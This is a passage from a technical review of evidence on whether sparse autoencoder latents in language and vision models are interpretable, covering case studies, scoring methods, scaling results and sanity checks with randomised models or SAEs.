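Ablating a latent gives better evidence of its effect on the model's output than measuring how active it is. The researchers gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels", and measured how much each latent contributed to predicting "sad" rather than "happy" as the next word. The two latents that contributed most respond to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness. The most active latents on this text were less informative, and included one for the word "be" in "want to be".

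The most thorough case study in Claude concerns a latent for errors in code. It is active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Steering it upwards on a correct program made the model invent an error message. Steering it to a negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the result the program would have produced without the fault. The researchers do not claim that this latent responds to all kinds of error, and they suspect that other latents cover further kinds.

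### Latents drawn at random

The blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues are the main evidence that such latents are common. On their scale, a score above 8 meant that a latent was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents, meaning that the rater had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the inputs and the promoted output tokens, and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Using its own descriptions, Claude picked out the tokens that a latent promotes with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

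These results support the nameability, specificity and effect of a typical latent in that dictionary. They do not test sensitivity, because the rater saw samples from different levels of activity and did not search for cases the latent had missed. The results also rely on only one rater. The sample excluded 168 dead latents and 292 active on fewer than one token in a million, together 11 per cent of the dictionary.

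Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with four other kinds of direction in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, 150 of each: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis, whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In the early layers, descriptions of the latents predicted their activity much better than descriptions of the other directions predicted theirs. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage.

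The scores may decline because SAEs work less well in late layers, or because late latents are easier to describe by their effects on the output, which the describing model was not given. The scores also came from a mixture of the strongest examples and random text, so they are a weak test of the descriptions at moderate activations.

Even in the early layers, a typical latent was much less tidy than the apostrophe latent. The researchers list the first five latents from layer 1, in the arbitrary order of the dictionary:

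| Description written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. The second latent's description did worse than one with no predictive value would have. The fourth latent's description suggests that the latent is still polysemantic.

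Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents from their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. The latents scored higher on both automated description and specificity. Most latents also did not closely match any single neuron, since 82 per cent of those in a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

All three studies found that latents are easier to name than neurons. That is an easy standard to meet, since the median neuron in the blind ratings was unintelligible. The finding would also hold even if many latents were mixed, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that a large share of random activations, especially in GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic".

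### Larger dictionaries

One response is to train larger dictionaries, in the hope of covering more concepts and describing each more precisely. To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues named a concept in a prompt, took the five latents most active on its last token, and had a person judge whether an automated description of any of them singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the dictionary with 34 million latents had one for only about 60 per cent of them.

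Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it appears in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, because 65 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own through a combination of others. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

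Gao and colleagues used three tests, mainly on GPT-2 Small, to measure how an autoencoder's quality changes with its size. They checked how well the best single latent predicted the answer in 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment. They also searched for short token patterns that explain when a latent is active. Finally, they ablated latents and measured how widely the effects spread over the possible next tokens. All three measures generally improved with the number of latents, which supports nameability, effect and, for the labelled concepts, specificity and sensitivity.

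Allowing more latents to be active at once improved the classification and ablation results but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. These trends broke down when the number of active latents approached 768, the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

Unlike these tests, *SAEBench* measures whether the latents separate one concept from another. It applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In one test, a classifier meant to recognise people's professions has also learned to rely on their gender. The researchers set a few gender-related latents to zero and measure whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In another, they copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the latents separate a city's country from its language, the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

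On Gemma-2-2B, increasing the number of SAE latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and the scores for automated descriptions, but it worsened absorption and, for most designs, results on the gender test. This last decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents they removed. They suspect feature splitting is the cause, because when a concept is split across many latents, removing a few leaves the rest of it in place. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally improved on the gender test as they grew. That advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because the smaller model represents professions and gender less reliably.

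Larger dictionaries are better for naming individual latents, but not for isolating a concept in a few of them. The best sparsity also depends on the aim. Descriptions tend to be better when few latents are active, but two of the measures of disentanglement were best with more than 400 active latents per token. The benchmark's recommended compromise is 50 to 150. In several of its tasks, methods without SAEs did better than any SAE, which is relevant to whether the latents are features of the model itself.

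### Newer models and practical uses

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are no longer current, and the newer evidence comes mostly from open models whose developers have released trained SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents in selected layers. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope (2026) covers every layer of Qwen 3.5 27B.

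The researchers at Google tested whether a language model could use a description of a latent to distinguish texts that activate it from texts that do not. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, latents that were active less often scored slightly better, while the width and sparsity of the SAE had little effect. This extends the evidence for nameability to newer models. The researchers add that there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team now gives fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

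Applied work is a harder test of the labels, because its results depend on the labels being right. *Forecasting With LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) aimed to have language models predict past events without using their knowledge of what happened. The researchers took questions from a prediction market and separated cases where a model chose the market's favourite at the time from those where it chose the eventual outcome instead. They then looked for latents whose activity differed between the two groups. In Gemma 3 27B, they discarded latents whose labels suggested a quirk of the data, such as "dates like 2023", and kept five.

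They steered these five latents on new tasks, such as predicting which companies a firm would want to buy, and kept the steering weak enough that the model's scores on general tests stayed above 90 per cent of normal. Only one, labelled "by and before", made the model rely less on later knowledge, though the other four had equally relevant labels, such as "years and subsequent events". Even the useful latent did not reliably change the answers to the market questions that had led the researchers to it. A plausible label and activity at the right moments therefore predicted a latent's effect poorly.

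Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to detect text written by AI. They had Google's Gemini describe each latent from 10 documents, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on 50 others. They kept the latents whose predicted and true activity had a correlation above 0.7, and trained a simple classifier on them. On text from unfamiliar sources, their best version reached an F1 score of 92, compared with 75 for a Gemma model trained directly as a detector. On text like the training data, the direct detector scored 98 and theirs scored 91.

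The researchers also used the descriptions to test what the latents respond to. For each latent, they asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove only the described property. The targeted latent's activity changed two to nine times as much as that of the others. The classifier's predictions changed roughly as expected, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.81 for reviews of scientific papers and 0.41 to 0.62 for general text. This is good evidence that the latents are nameable and specific, but it doesn't show that they affect the language model's own output, because the predictions come from a separate classifier that reads the latents.

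For some latents, the researchers also turned the descriptions into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5. The others were too broad to varying degrees. Even a description with a perfect score can be too broad. If a latent responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never occurs elsewhere in the data, the description "Tom" will still get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well, even though the latent is inactive on most other uses of the word. In both cases the latent is specific to the concept in its label (active only when it appears) but not sensitive to it (active whenever it appears), and only a test with enough near misses would reveal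 this.

### How much of the model the latents explain

A dictionary could consist entirely of monosemantic latents and still leave out much of what the model represents. Two measures address this. Unexplained variance compares the SAE's reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

unexplained variance = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. The measure is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than the average. It treats all parts of the activation alike, whether or not the model uses them. The other measure, loss recovered, replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model runs:

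loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstructions, and L₀ its loss when the activations are set to zero.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP layer of a one-layer model | 4,096 | 79% of loss recovered |
| Bricken and colleagues | The same layer | 131,072 | 94.5% of loss recovered |
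| Templeton and colleagues | Residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | At most 35% of variance unexplained |
| Gao and colleagues | Residual stream of GPT-4 | 16 million | 98.2% of loss recovered |

The figure for GPT-4 is the highest mostly because of the baseline used. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so L₀ is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the stream is set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2 per cent then gives a loss of 2.18, and an increase of 0.18 can be large for a language model. In the one-layer model, setting the MLP layer to zero leaves the rest of the network intact, so the 79 per cent comes from a stricter test.

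Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure an SAE's reconstructions by the computing power needed to train a language model with the same loss. By this measure, their SAE with 16 million latents discards a lot of information, because GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

More latents help, but perhaps only up to a point. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, the researchers fitted a formula for the unexplained variance with n latents in total and k active at each token:

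exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The formula's first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but its second does not depend on dictionary size. For 128 active latents, the formula gives about 28 per cent unexplained variance with a million latents and 23 per cent with 16 million. The unexplained variance never falls below about 18 per cent, however large the dictionary. The fit holds only when few latents are active, and extending it to unlimited dictionaries is speculative. The researchers suggest that the remainder, if this limit is real, could be noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. Multidimensional features such as circles are one candidate for such structure.

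Neither measure depends on whether anyone understands the latents. A stricter test replaces each latent's value with the value its description predicts, then measures the model's loss. Gao and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, using token patterns as the descriptions. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could, and the results improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. But token patterns cannot express most of the concepts that make latents interesting.

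Descriptions in ordinary English would be more expressive but expensive. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents this way would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. McDougall and colleagues still list as open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. There is therefore direct evidence that most sampled latents in particular dictionaries are interpretable, but no comparable evidence that these latents explain most of what a large model does.

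## The evidence in vision models

Researchers test latents in vision models much as they do in language models, but the tests are harder to run. No short rule detects a koala the way character codes detect Arabic script, and many vision models output a list of numbers instead of a prediction that people can read. The evidence therefore comes from looking at images, from scores that approximate human judgement, and from models that describe or draw pictures, where changing a latent has a visible effect.

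### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are its curve detectors, which each respond to curves within a limited range of orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the latents on computer-drawn curves. Some latents closely matched known neurons. Others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect, so studying neurons one at a time would have missed them.

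The SAEs also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into a latent for each orientation and a latent that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the mixed latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the mixed latent's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-orientation latents rose. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate features. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples without measuring how common such latents are.

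In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the new curve detectors are fragments of a single feature. Their method groups latents into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, but lets the values within an active block vary freely. A block can therefore represent a whole curved shape in activation space (a concept manifold). On artificial data built from known shapes, these blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE.

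In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves at every orientation. As the researchers rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution to the activation traced a closed loop. About 59 per cent of its variance came from a component that went round once per rotation, and 18 per cent from one that went round twice. This second component is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues think that some neurons take input from it, which would explain why earlier researchers found curve detectors that do not distinguish between the two orientations.

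If this is right, the latents that fill the gaps are extra samples from a continuous range, and their number depends on dictionary size. Fel and colleagues call these extra latents an artefact of the SAE. However, InceptionV1 also divides orientations among separate neurons, so the SAE is not the only source of the division. Gorton's latents are specific and easy to name under either description.

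### A score for images

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) wanted to rate thousands of latents without having people look at each one. They mainly studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. They trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually with one activation per image and about 20 active latents.

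Their MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are. A second network, Meta's DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The researchers then rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Each pair of images gets a weight, which is the product of the two rescaled activations. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

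score = sum of aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / sum of aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the rescaled activation on image i, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose there are two pictures of koalas and one of a bus. A latent has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.5 on the koalas and 0.2 on the bus. A less selective neuron has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. (These values are for illustration. In a real calculation, the lowest and highest values over the whole collection would be 0 and 1.)

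| Pair | Similarity | Weight for the latent | Weight for the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala 1 and koala 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Koala 1 and bus | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Koala 2 and bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Score | | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The latent's score is 0.43 divided by 0.8, or 0.54. The neuron's score is 0.35, close to the unweighted average of the three similarities (0.33), because the pairs have roughly equal weights.

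The formula in an early version of the preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Under that formula, every image on which a latent is inactive would lower its score, and a latent that responds to 50 near-identical pictures out of 50,000 would score about 0.000001. The same version reports scores of up to 1.00, so the researchers must have divided by the sum of the weights, as the published formula does.

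To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 images and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each set contained the images that most strongly activated one latent or neuron. In all, 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs of sets, with three answers for each pair. The majority agreed with the score in 56.6 per cent of cases when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in every case when they differed by more than 0.8. The overall agreement rate of 82.8 per cent is calculated as if all differences from 0 to 0.9 were equally common.

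In a real dictionary, small differences in score between latents are more common than large ones. In one of the SAEs used in the study, the scores have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so two latents picked at random will often differ by less than 0.2. For differences that small, people agreed with the score only 57 to 66 per cent of the time. The score is good for distinguishing very focused latents from very unfocused ones, but not for ranking typical latents.

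### The best latents and the average ones

The published results emphasise the highest-scoring latent in each dictionary. Without an SAE, the best score in CLIP is 0.01. With an SAE, the best is between 0.57 and 0.86 at an expansion factor of 1 and reaches 1.00 at a factor of 64, in all five layers that the researchers studied. The averages in the preprint's appendix look quite different. These are the figures for Matryoshka SAEs, which usually had higher best scores than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size:

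| Expansion factor | Best, layer 11 | Mean, layer 11 | Best, last layer | Mean, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

In layer 11, about halfway through the model, the average latent scores only slightly higher than the average neuron, even though the best latent scores 1.00. In the last layer, the average improves more, but it peaks at an expansion factor of 4 and then declines.

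A wider dictionary has an advantage in any comparison of best scores, because it has more latents to choose from. At a factor of 64, the last layer has 49,152 latents, compared with 768 neurons. A latent can also get an extreme score by being active on very few images. If only two images activate it, its score is the similarity between them, which is close to 1 if they are near-duplicates. Rarely active latents would also explain why the lowest scores are lower in wide dictionaries, reaching −0.12 in the last layer.

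In the last layer, the best score rises from 0.01 to 0.82 even when the SAE has only as many latents as the layer has neurons, so the number of latents cannot explain all of the improvement. About 90 per cent of the latents in that SAE score higher than the neurons. Sparsity affects the scores more than the number of latents does. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active latent per image, the mean score was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31 per cent of the variance of the activations. With 50 active latents, it explained 75 per cent, and the mean score fell to 0.07.

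The baseline of 0.01 also exaggerates how much worse the neurons are than the SAE latents. The paper's "neurons" are individual coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or output, and there is little reason to expect these to be meaningful. They usually take both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, nearly every image has a substantial activation. Like the unselective neuron in the example, such a coordinate scores roughly the average similarity of all pairs of images, even if the images that activate it most strongly have a lot in common. This is probably why the neurons' mean score is 0.0135 in all five layers and scores hardly vary from one neuron to the next. The latents do select similar images, because sparsity alone would not give them high scores. A latent active on a random handful of images would also score about 0.01.

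The scores also depend on which network measures similarity. When the researchers replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the average score of the neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, while the average for Matryoshka SAEs in the last layer was between 0.54 and 0.62. The SAE latents still scored higher, and people agreed with the two networks about equally often, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

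Both judges compare whole images, which is a problem for concepts that concern only part of an image or apply to different kinds of object. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes a group of DINOv2 latents for the undersides of things, which are active on the lower regions of birds, zebras, cats and aeroplanes. Such a latent may respond to only one concept, but it would probably get a low score because whole pictures of zebras and aeroplanes do not look alike.

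The score is also higher for narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with the sizes of its five groups of latents matched to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. The mean score rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specific one. A latent for mammals may be as monosemantic as one for koalas, but its images will be less similar to each other. Of the five claims behind the word "monosemantic", the score measures a kind of specificity. It does not measure whether the latent misses relevant images, whether anyone can name its concept or whether the model uses it.

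### Changing what a model describes or draws

Pach and colleagues tested the last of these with LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images. CLIP divides an image into small squares, called patches, and LLaVA passes CLIP's activations for these patches to a language model. The researchers inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model, set one latent to a chosen value on every patch and left the language model unchanged. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then was only about pencils.

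They repeated this with 100 latents and ten prompts, and also used negative values to remove concepts from descriptions of images. They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge the results. For comparison, they also steered with the standard difference-in-means method, which adds or subtracts the difference between two average activations.

| Outcome | SAE latent | Difference in means |
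|---|---|---|
| Added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents were no better at adding or removing a concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. One would expect less damage if their directions contain less unrelated material. Still, adding a concept failed more often than it succeeded. Pach and colleagues note that high-scoring latents do not always have precise effects. A latent for golden retrievers can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, perhaps because the language model distinguishes breeds less finely than CLIP does. Some latents that clearly detect something have no visible effect.

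Image generators allow a more direct test because their output is a picture. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image matching a text prompt. They trained SAEs on four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt influences the image. Each SAE had 5,120 latents, an expansion factor of 4.

Their test starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with a bunny. The model generates both images from the same noise, and another network marks where each animal is. The researchers then copy some of the latents active on the pig into the run that draws the bunny and remove some of the bunny's own. A good set of latents should make the picture fit the pig prompt better without changing much else. The test has nine kinds of edit and 296 prompt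 pairs, which the researchers selected by hand so that both images and the marked areas were correct.

In eight of the nine kinds of edit, transferring latents brought the picture closer to the new prompt than transferring neurons or whole activations did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. Steering with whole activations was still highly effective, and transferring more and more latents gives nearly the same result, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. The latents are therefore useful because they make it possible to transfer only part of the difference between two images.

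The blocks also had different roles. Latents from one block mattered most for colour, material, background and style, and those from another for objects and their details. The researchers trained the SAEs on images that SDXL Turbo generated in a single step. Without further training, the SAEs also worked when SDXL Turbo used four steps, and in the original SDXL model, which takes many more. These results are good evidence that groups of latents have effects that fit what they detect, but weaker evidence about single latents, because most edits transferred many at once.

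### Models trained on images alone

CLIP learned from captions, and SDXL Turbo follows written prompts. DINOv2 learned from images without any text, so it is a better test of whether readable latents depend on language. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) presents a dictionary of more than 32,000 DINOv2 latents and examines which of them matter for different tasks. Finding the outlines of objects relies on latents for borders, and estimating distance relies on three groups of latents that correspond to depth cues known from research on human vision. Classification uses some latents, which the paper calls "Elsewhere" concepts, that are active everywhere in an image except on the object being classified. Someone who looked only at the patches where such a latent is active would not see the object it depends on.

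Few DINOv2 latents match ordinary categories, though many more do than neurons or random directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scores how well each latent covers a concept in an existing hierarchy of categories. Of 491,520 SAE latents from all layers of DINOv2, 479 scored above 0.99, or about one in a thousand. Only six of an equal number of random directions did, and none of the model's 61,440 neurons. The remaining latents may still be interpretable, since a hierarchy of this kind may have no entry for a border, a shadow or the underside of an animal.

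Such models may also need more than one direction per concept. Fel and colleagues applied their block method to DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and found that blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations most compactly. Even blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. One block responded to lighting. When the researchers moved the sun in computer-generated scenes, the block's strength followed the scenes' brightness.

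### Do captions make latents easier to name?

The latents of a model trained to match images with captions might be easier to name, because that training rewards representing what people mention in captions. There is some evidence that caption training changes which concepts a model represents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one shared dictionary for several vision models and looks for latents that are active in only one of them. Those specific to DINOv2 include latents for perspective, depth and the tilt of an image. Those specific to SigLIP, a Google model that learned from captions, include latents that respond both to a thing and to text about it in the image. Tilt and perspective have names too, but people seldom mention them in captions.

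Training with captions shows no clear advantage in MonoSemanticity scores. Pach and colleagues compared the best latents in the last layers of four models. At an expansion factor of 4, the best score was 0.92 for WebSSL, which learned from images alone, and between 0.85 and 0.89 for CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2, which learned from images and text. However, these scores cover only the best latent in each model, and they were computed using DINOv2, which also learned from images alone and so may favor WebSSL. The scores are also computed without naming what a latent represents.

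Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested latents' names directly by adapting automated interpretation to images. They trained SAEs on activations for single patches, divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. One of Google's Gemma language models then proposed a concept from five images that strongly activate a latent, and predicted the latent's values on five more such images and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values. It fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so the descriptions carry relevant information.

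They also gave the task to 16 people, for two latents that the model had labelled "branches" and "water". The people's and the model's scores on individual images correlated at 0.62, but with only 14 usable images the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. This correlation is much weaker evidence than the 1,000 comparisons behind the MonoSemanticity score.

Averaged over three sets of photographs, the naming scores were:

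| Type of SAE | DINOv2 (images only) | ViT (class labels) | SigLIP (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. SigLIP was slightly ahead with the ReLU SAEs, but DINOv2 was clearly ahead with matching pursuit, which also gave the highest scores. The matching pursuit SAEs were the only really sparse ones in the comparison, with 0.8 per cent of their latents active at a time. About half were active in the ReLU SAEs, so the ReLU results may be weak evidence about SAEs as researchers normally use them.

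If the test is biased, it probably favours SigLIP, because LLaVA uses CLIP to encode images and is likely to describe what a caption-trained model represents. A description of one square also loses most information about depth and position, which are among the concepts specific to DINOv2. The naming method therefore does not easily explain DINOv2's lead with matching pursuit. The models also differ in size, design and training images, and none of these studies compares two models that differ only in whether they learned from captions. On present evidence, training on captions influences what a model's latents represent, but a model trained without captions can still have nameable latents.

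A more basic problem with the scores is that, in the same experiments, Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between their naming score and the MonoSemanticity score. For example, the matching pursuit SAE for DINOv2 had the highest naming score of all on a subset of ImageNet, 0.43, but a mean MonoSemanticity score of only 0.001. The ReLU SAE for ViT had the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, on photographs of birds, but a naming score of 0.16.

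Part of the explanation may be that the naming score compares individual squares, while the MonoSemanticity score compares whole images. A latent for branches can be easy to name even if the pictures around the branches have little in common. All the patch-based SAEs scored far below those that Pach and colleagues had trained mostly on one activation per image. A vision latent may therefore look monosemantic on one measure but not on the other, so a claim about how many latents are monosemantic means little unless it specifies the measure.

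## Whether the features belong to the model

A latent that responds to one nameable thing may reflect something the model learned. It may also reflect the statistics of the input, which shape the activations of almost any network, or the SAE's own training, which might have produced different latents from a different random start. Interpretability scores alone cannot separate these explanations, so researchers have tried randomising the model or parts of the SAE, training the same SAE many times, and comparing latents with simpler tools.

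### Models with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any latents found in it must come from the input, the architecture or the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third was the model before training. They used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64.

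A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from every SAE. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of most versions about equally well. The gap in scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

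Heap and colleagues also ran a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. Its scores were close to 0.5. The scores evidently depended more on each token having a consistent vector than on the model having learned anything.

Some latents in the random models seem to respond to a single token. One is most active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model-generated description was that this latent responds to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but a simpler explanation is that it responds to the token itself. Others respond to "papers", "tasks" and "small".

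Sparse input can produce such latents without any learning. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

This is again a sparse sum, with the same strengths z and new directions, the columns of WD. The three features in the triangle would still be three features after multiplication by W, but at different angles, unless W flattened the plane. In a language model, the tokens are a very sparse input, because each position holds exactly one of about 50,000 possible tokens. The residual stream carries the token's vector through the whole network. The SAE for the largest Pythia model has about 260,000 latents, enough for several per token in the vocabulary.

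Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors, and random noise with the same mean and spread, through a small random network with a ReLU. In both cases, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure added by the random layers explains more of their results.

One reply is that the latents of trained models are more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more. The entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but was lower and did not increase in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The researchers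 therefore claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

Another reply is to test how latents affect the model's output. Ablating the Arabic latent made Bricken and colleagues' model worse at predicting Arabic, whereas a model with random weights has no useful predictions to damage. Heap and colleagues leave random models out of their comparison of loss recovered because the loss of these models is very high with or without an SAE. A sensible effect on the output is stronger evidence that a feature belongs to the model than a good description is, because later layers must have learned to use the direction.

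The result may also depend on the type of data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units are rare, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be. If so, SAEs may extract nearly as much meaningful structure from random models as from trained ones only for some kinds of data.

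### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents per SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learned. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

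| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 58% | 60% |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing score comes from SAEBench's test with Tokyo and Paris. Predictions of whether a text would activate a latent, based on the latent's description, were 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent accurate for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

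Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the version kept near its random start, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a different, learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully random parts reconstruct activations much worse and have lower editing scores. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had descriptions that were more than 70 per cent accurate.

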